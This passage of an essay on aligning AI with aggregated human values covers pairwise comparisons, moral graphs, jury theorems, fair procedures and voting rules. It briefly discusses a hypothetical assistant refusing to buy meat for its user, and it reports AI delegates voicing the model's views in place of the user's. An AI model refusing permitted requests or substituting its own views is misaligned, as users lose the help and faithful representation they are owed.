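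Their second argument is that some values have no common measure. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to say that either option is better, or that the two are equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would decide the choice, but it may well not. Giving each option a single score can't represent this, because either one score is higher or the two are equal.

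Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also interpret annotators' choices as judgments of how good an answer is *of its kind*, since developers usually ask which answer is more helpful, less harmful or closer to the instructions. In the earlier example, someone who believes assisted dying isn't wrong could sincerely mark the neutral answer as better because they think a good assistant shouldn't take sides. It would be a mistake to treat that mark as a moral verdict on the practice.

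They conclude that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people affected. They think a good general assistant would leave a hard choice to the user without pretending to know the answer, leave room for the user's values to change, and refuse to harm others. They still accept learned rewards for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another.

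The point about annotators seems right, and it means that the instructions partly determine what a vote is about. But people's views still need to be combined, because people also disagree about whether a good assistant should stay neutral on assisted dying. Comparing answers may still be the easiest way to find out what they think.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues tried asking people for their values directly. They object that the public statements behind Collective Constitutional AI mixed values with policies, goals and vague aspirations. They doubt that everyone who agreed with a statement such as "The AI should be fun" had the same value in mind. One-word values such as "freedom" or "tradition" are no better, because they give a model little guidance.

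Their method starts from a specific question that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviews each participant about what a good response should pay attention to and summarises the interview as a *values card*. Participants then see two cards and say which is wiser for that situation. Their answers form a *moral graph*, in which each link leads from one card to another that people consider wiser for that situation.

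The cards can reveal agreement between people whose slogans conflict. "Pro-choice" conflicts with "follow the word of the religious leader", but one response could meet two of the criteria that participants gave, by encouraging the person to make her own choice without imposing an agenda and helping her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.

The researchers tested the method on 500 Americans and three divisive questions. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not the wisest on it. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top without anyone naming those people as experts in advance.

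People can feel well represented without being well represented, because a fluent summary can sound like their own view. The Habermolt study found signs that AI delegates were expressing the model's views as well as the user's. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model on the graph to future work, so their trial didn't test whether a model that followed the cards would give answers endorsed by the people who wrote them. The method also still relies on votes about which of two cards is wiser. These pairwise comparisons can produce cycles, and people might answer differently a week later.

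### In defence of comparisons

Most of these criticisms leave pairwise comparisons useful as evidence of people's values, though not as a complete account of them. A person can make dozens in a session, and because the choices are concrete, nobody has to guess what "fairness" means to the voter. The food donation study found that comparisons also predict people's later choices fairly well. The instability is mostly confined to hard cases, and the 2024 simulations by Keswani and colleagues suggest that comparisons work well if noise and changes of mind are small and the formula is approximately right.

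People's statements about their own values have faults too. After making their choices, the participants in the kidney interviews looked at five descriptions of ways to decide. Many said that assigning weights to characteristics came closest to what they had done, but they could only say which weights were larger. Some described the policy they would recommend rather than how they had decided. Keswani and colleagues learned more from the reasons people gave while working through a particular pair of patients.

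Turning a stated value into something a machine can use also requires choices that the speaker never made. Flanigan and Si note that "save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule is better the more often it saves the larger group, or that a rule fails if it ever does otherwise. These two interpretations rank imperfect rules very differently.

They propose combining the two sources. A system would first ask people to describe their priorities, then use comparisons to estimate the weights, and ask for reasons along the way in case a new priority comes up. Ruth could say that she wants the food shared fairly, and the system would no longer have to read her votes as a preference for the north. It would still need to ask about whole rules, because comparisons of single cases can't reveal the weight of a priority that cancels out.

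### Testing whether a moral vote is valid

A ballot is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure, in this case the voter's values. Developers usually check whether a model predicts held-out answers of the same type, but this doesn't show whether the answers express the voters' values. To find that out, developers would need to compare the answers with other evidence of those values.

A developer could compare votes with the same people's considered judgments. A sample of voters could return after a week, see some of the cases again, discuss them and explain any change. The developer could then measure how often the original ballot matched the later judgment, and whether people who switched gave a reason or couldn't remember their first answer. These figures should be judged against a realistic maximum. If people give their usual answer to a hard case only 86% of the time, no model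 can predict more than 86% of their answers to it.

The new cases should also include some where rival accounts of a voter's reasoning predict different votes. For example, a choice between a patient with two dependents and a patient with one would distinguish a voter who counts dependents from one who only considers whether a patient has any. If a developer tests only typical cases, both accounts may fit the votes equally well.

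Ruth's problem doesn't show up in any single case, so it needs a different test. Voters would have to see the learned rule's overall results, such as the share of food that each side of town receives, next to those of an alternative rule. If most of them rejected a rule that matched their votes almost perfectly, the ballot would have failed to capture something they care about. Voters should be able to say that they can't decide, and the developer should check whether the mismatches mainly affect a minority or people with complicated views.

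Finally, the developer could rerun the election using the considered judgments instead of the original ballots and count how often the winner changes. Individual errors may cancel out in a large vote, or they may all favor the same outcome, as they would in a town of people like Ruth. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability for each person but not for the group's verdict.

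## Why a vote should decide a moral question

Even if every ballot perfectly expressed its voter's values, the losing side could still ask why a vote should settle a moral question. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, distinguish two kinds of reason for accepting an AI system's verdict on a contested issue. We might accept it because it is likely to be correct, as when we defer to a surgeon, or because it comes from a legitimate procedure, as when we accept an election result even though our candidate lost.

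These reasons can lead to different voting rules. Someone who wants the correct answer might give better judges more votes, which someone who wants a fair procedure might refuse to do.

### Votes as evidence

The classic argument that votes are evidence is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. An odd number n of voters each have the same probability p of choosing the right one, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is then

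P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above ½, this chance rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
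|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | over 0.99 |

The majority vote of 101 people is almost always right if each person is somewhat more reliable than a coin toss, but almost always wrong if each is somewhat less reliable.

If the premises held for moral questions, even a modest majority would be overwhelming evidence for its answer. Suppose 101 people vote 61 to 40 that assisted dying isn't wrong, and each has a 0.6 chance of being right. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are (0.6/0.4)^21, or about 5,000 to 1. Hardly anyone would think such a vote settled the question, so presumably we don't believe the premises.

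### Competence and shared mistakes

The competence premise is hard to check. Schuster and Kilov compare moral judgment with face recognition, where a system trained on ordinary people's labels can learn to identify faces too blurry for any of them to recognise. Developers can trust that system because they can test it on blurry photographs of people whose identity they know. Nobody has an answer key for contested moral questions. People probably do better than chance on easy moral questions, but we need a vote least for those.

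The theorem also doesn't favour the general public over experts. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) points out that supporters of expert rule can apply the theorem to a vote among experts. In the table, eleven experts who are each right with probability 0.7 do better than 101 members of the public at 0.55, but worse than 101 at 0.6. To choose between the two groups, a developer would need to know how reliable each one is.

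Independence is an even bigger problem. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but they may still share evidence, a culture or a way of framing the question. Suppose each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right on 90% of questions. On the other 10%, something they share misleads them, and the chance falls to 0.4. A single voter is right 58% of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 88%. Adding more voters can't raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

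Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the jury theorem for situations like this. Large crowds can be wrong, but they are still more reliable than small groups, provided voters are at least as likely to be well informed as to be misled to the same degree. This conclusion is more believable than Condorcet's, and it still gives some support to asking many people.

Adding voters cancels out individual moral mistakes but not a prejudice that most of them share. Schuster and Kilov imagine a society that wrongly thinks cars should endanger the old to protect the young, perhaps because its culture glorifies youth. They claim only that someone could reasonably think this view is wrong, not that it is. That person would have no reason to trust a system trained on the majority's judgments, and recruiting another 10,000 annotators from the same culture wouldn't help.

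A developer who wants to use votes as evidence should therefore look for voters whose mistakes are likely to differ. AI delegates that all run on the same language model are a poor choice, because the model is a common cause of their errors. When the voters are ethical theories, the theorem doesn't apply, because the credence in each theory already reflects the evidence for it.

### Is there a right answer?

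The jury theorem assumes that one answer is right whatever the voters decide. This doesn't require moral facts to exist independently of human minds. As the encyclopedia notes, a standard that a society has constructed would be enough, as long as it existed before the vote. But the standard can't simply be the result of the vote. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that it would be circular to praise the crowd's answers as better according to the crowd. (This is a different Baum from Kevin Baum, who wrote with Steingrüber and with Slavkovik.)

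Steingrüber and Baum see a further tension. People often propose a vote because they aren't sure that moral questions have right answers, yet the theorem assumes that they do. The tension seems manageable, because a vote might help to find the right answer if there is one, and can't get it wrong if there isn't. But if there is no right answer, there must be some other reason to follow the majority.

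### Votes as a fair procedure

A vote can also be a fair way to settle a disagreement, whether or not it finds the truth. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the central task is to find fair principles for AI, not true ones, and that people with very different moral beliefs should be able to endorse these principles on reflection.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed this idea in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), whose subtitle describes alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". They criticise two common goals for AI systems: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither goal gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties in different domains. Nor does either adequately address the need to justify what the system does to the people it affects, who may disagree deeply about values. They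 therefore propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process.

In a headcount on the photograph, the person in it gets one vote among millions, if she gets one at all. But she has far more at stake than someone scrolling past, and a procedure that treats claims fairly should take that into account. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from AI-Humanity, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients need the same kidney and one has a claim twice as strong, a lottery could give that patient a two-thirds chance. Random dictatorship also uses a lottery, but its odds depend on how many people favour each option, not on the strength of their claims.

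The process should also involve discussion. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls for principles that result from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. These principles may vary with local customs and the practice involved, so a medical assistant and a storytelling app could follow different ones.

Ordinary preference data gives people on the losing side much less reason to accept the outcome than a vote does. Schuster and Kilov compare a referendum on whether past substance abuse should affect a patient's place on a transplant list with a system that learns from people's judgments about individual patients. In the referendum, people can debate the policy, know what they are voting for and see how their votes determine the result. With the learned system, the policy doesn't exist until training is over, and nobody can tell how any particular judgment affected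 it.

Steingrüber and Baum reply that this criticism is misdirected, because crowdsourced judgments, RLHF and Constitutional AI are ways of putting norms into a system, not of deciding what the norms should be. The public could first settle the norms democratically, and developers could then use any of these methods. That is true, but it means that the democratic decision has to be made separately, and a developer can't claim public consent just because many annotators supplied comparisons.

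Even a good procedure may not be enough. Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a few weak principles, and that whoever adds stronger ones will again be imposing them on others. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that agreement on a procedure doesn't remove the other sources of misalignment.

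### When people can go elsewhere

How much justification people are owed also depends on their alternatives. In an example from Steingrüber and Baum, an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its user. If the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. But if everyone has to shop through the same assistant, its designers are restricting what people can do and need a good reason for doing so.

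Letting people choose among systems with different values would protect users without requiring them to agree. But it would not protect people affected by someone else's system, such as a pedestrian in the path of a self-driving car.

### What has to be settled before the vote

A vote can't settle everything, because somebody has to set it up. Seth Baum identifies three decisions that designers must make first:

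- **Standing:** whose views count?
- **Measurement:** how will the designers find out what those views are?
- **Aggregation:** how will they combine the views into one?

Each decision can change the result. For example, if a self-driving car learns its driving style only from its passengers, the preferences of the people who breathe its exhaust don't count. Baum cites a study in which programming alone changed cars' energy efficiency by 13%, which could matter a great deal across a whole fleet.

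Baum illustrates the problem of measuring people's values with an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will speed, while one that follows her view of how she should drive will save energy. Designers could try to predict what she would want after careful reflection, but reflection can lead to troubling conclusions. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, concluded after careful argument that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out.

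Aggregation can go wrong even when nobody has chosen a rule for combining preferences. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so people who talked to it more had more influence. A vocal minority taught it to be obscene, although many other people didn't want that.

Designers can't avoid these decisions by leaving them to the AI system, because they would still have to decide how the system should make them. They could hold a preliminary vote on who gets to vote, but they would also have to choose who votes in that one. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

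Baum concludes that a vote reduces how far designers impose their own views but can't fully prevent it, and that these three decisions may matter more than whether to hold a vote. The reduction is still worthwhile, because a designer who chooses a voting rule without knowing the ballots has much less control over the result than one who chooses the answer directly. This advantage disappears if the designer sees the ballots first. In the 60/40 profile, for example, choosing between Copeland and Borda would then be the same as choosing between A and B.

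### Voters who can't take part

Children are among those with the most at stake, but they can't vote, and about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks leaving children out may not matter much if their parents can vote, since parents care a great deal about their children's future. But young people's views can differ from their parents', for example on gay and transgender people, so leaving young people out could affect how a chatbot talks about these groups.

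Future people can't rely on present voters in the same way. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value gains and losses that are further in the future. The estimated annual discount rates ranged from −6%, which means the future matters more than the present, to infinity, which means it doesn't matter at all. A developer could get almost any policy towards future generations by choosing which study to use.

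Animals exist now but can't fill in a questionnaire. Researchers can observe their behaviour or scan their brains, but then have to interpret the results. Baum warns that farm robots that learn their values only from humans could continue the abuse of livestock, or make it worse if the robots learn from managers and replace workers who had some sympathy for the animals.

The usual solution is a *proxy*, someone who votes on behalf of those who can't. The designer must then decide how many votes the proxy gets. One vote for each future person would let the proxy outvote everyone alive, while a single vote would count all future generations as one person. AI systems would raise the same problem if they were ever given standing, because their owners could copy them without limit.

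A proxy also needs some idea of what is good for a cow or for people in the year 2300, and they can't vote on that themselves. It may be simpler to protect their interests directly. A utilitarian theory can count a chicken's suffering without needing its vote, and a procedure based on claims can include the claims of those who can't vote. With either approach, the designer has to judge who matters morally.

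Control over standing can also be abused. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could bias an AI system by manipulating the values of the society it learns from. In extreme cases, they could change who belongs to that society through fertility policy or even genocide.

### Moving the moral choice

Baum and Slavkovik take the argument about hidden decisions further. They think developers turn to social aggregation hoping to avoid the hard work of moral reasoning, such as deciding how to weigh dignity against history. But a vote only moves that work to the design of the procedure, where it is harder to see.

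The photograph example shows how this happens. If a platform asks users only whether to leave the post alone or remove it, leaving it alone wins under the 60/40 profile. If the platform adds the option of a warning screen and uses the Borda count, the warning screen wins. If it gives the person in the photograph a veto, the result could change again. Choosing any of these procedures means answering the original question of how much the objections of a minority, or of one especially affected person, should count.

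Treating all voters alike involves a moral choice. Baum and Slavkovik note that we might let someone choose the restaurant on their birthday, and that a doctor's judgment may deserve more weight in deciding which patients to treat first. They also cite Amartya Sen's condition that some matters should be left to the individual. If someone thinks nudity is wrong and wants their own phone to block it, deciding this by a vote among all phone users would violate that person's autonomy. So someone has to decide which questions are suitable for a vote before any votes are counted.

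Supporters of social choice can accept much of this. In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and colleagues argued that social choice theory should guide AI alignment when people's feedback conflicts. According to Baum and Slavkovik, Conitzer and colleagues emphasise properties such as resistance to near-duplicate options and to strategic voting. The best reply on supporters' behalf is that developers already aggregate people's judgments, so the alternative to an explicit rule is usually a hidden one. People can inspect an explicit rule and object to it. If a developer announced that it would train on majority labels, for example, critics could object that this ignores the size of the minority.

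This reply gives a good reason to choose a voting rule openly, though it doesn't show that any rule is morally neutral. Baum and Slavkovik reach a similar position. They don't reject social aggregation, but they want its procedures to have explicit assumptions and remain open to challenge and revision. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far a well-chosen rule can settle moral questions.

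### Asking people which rule they prefer

If the choice of rule is itself a moral question, developers could ask the public to make it. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested which of two rules better matches people's intuitions. The *utilitarian sum* adds up the benefits to each group, weighted by the group's size. The *Nash product* raises each group's benefit to the power of the group's size and multiplies the results, which penalises options that leave one group with very little.

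Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper medical visits. In one scenario, the two most important proposals reduced the cost of a visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
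| Unequal | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The unequal proposal has the higher sum, and the equal one has the higher product. Participants had to pick the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers, while others also saw a chart in which area represented the sum, a chart in which volume represented the product, or both. Each condition had 102 participants, who gave 216 responses to scenarios where the sum and product favoured different proposals and 132 to scenarios where they favoured the same one.

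| What participants saw | Chose the product's winner when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's winner when the rules disagreed | Chose the shared winner when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |

People clearly preferred the product, even with the area chart, which should have favoured the sum. But those who saw only numbers picked the shared winner just 42% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%, so many of them probably struggled with the task. The phrase "best compromise" may also have encouraged people to choose the more equal proposal, and they might answer differently if asked which proposal would do the most good.

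Moore and colleagues chose these scenarios because the two rules give different answers in them, but the rules often agree elsewhere. When they applied both rules to existing datasets, the rules disagreed on 15% of everyday moral dilemmas and only 0.7% of Moral Machine cases. The participants were all adults in the United States, and they knew exactly how much each group would gain. A developer with only ballots would have to estimate those gains.

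The product is attractive when groups or ethical theories lack a common unit, because multiplying all of one group's benefits by 1,000 doesn't change which proposal wins. But the choice of zero matters. If we add 100 to every benefit in the example, the unequal proposal has the higher product, at about 4.1 million compared with 3.4 million.

Even if larger studies confirmed the result everywhere, a developer who adopted the Nash product because most people preferred it would be using a majority vote to choose a rule that doesn't itself decide by majority. The Nash product depends on how much each group gains. The studies would also involve the same three design decisions. Moore and colleagues gave standing to American adults, and support for the Nash product ranged from 54% to 76% depending on how they measured opinion. Holding another vote on how to run the study would require choosing a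 rule for that vote too.

A democratic procedure can't justify its own rules, which Steingrüber and Baum call the *bootstrapping problem*. A panel of experts has the same problem, because someone has to choose its members. At some point a developer has to adopt a rule for reasons other than a vote, such as how the rule affects minorities or how easily voters can understand it. The rule can let voters replace it later, as men-only electorates did when they gave women the vote, but the women had to wait until enough men agreed.
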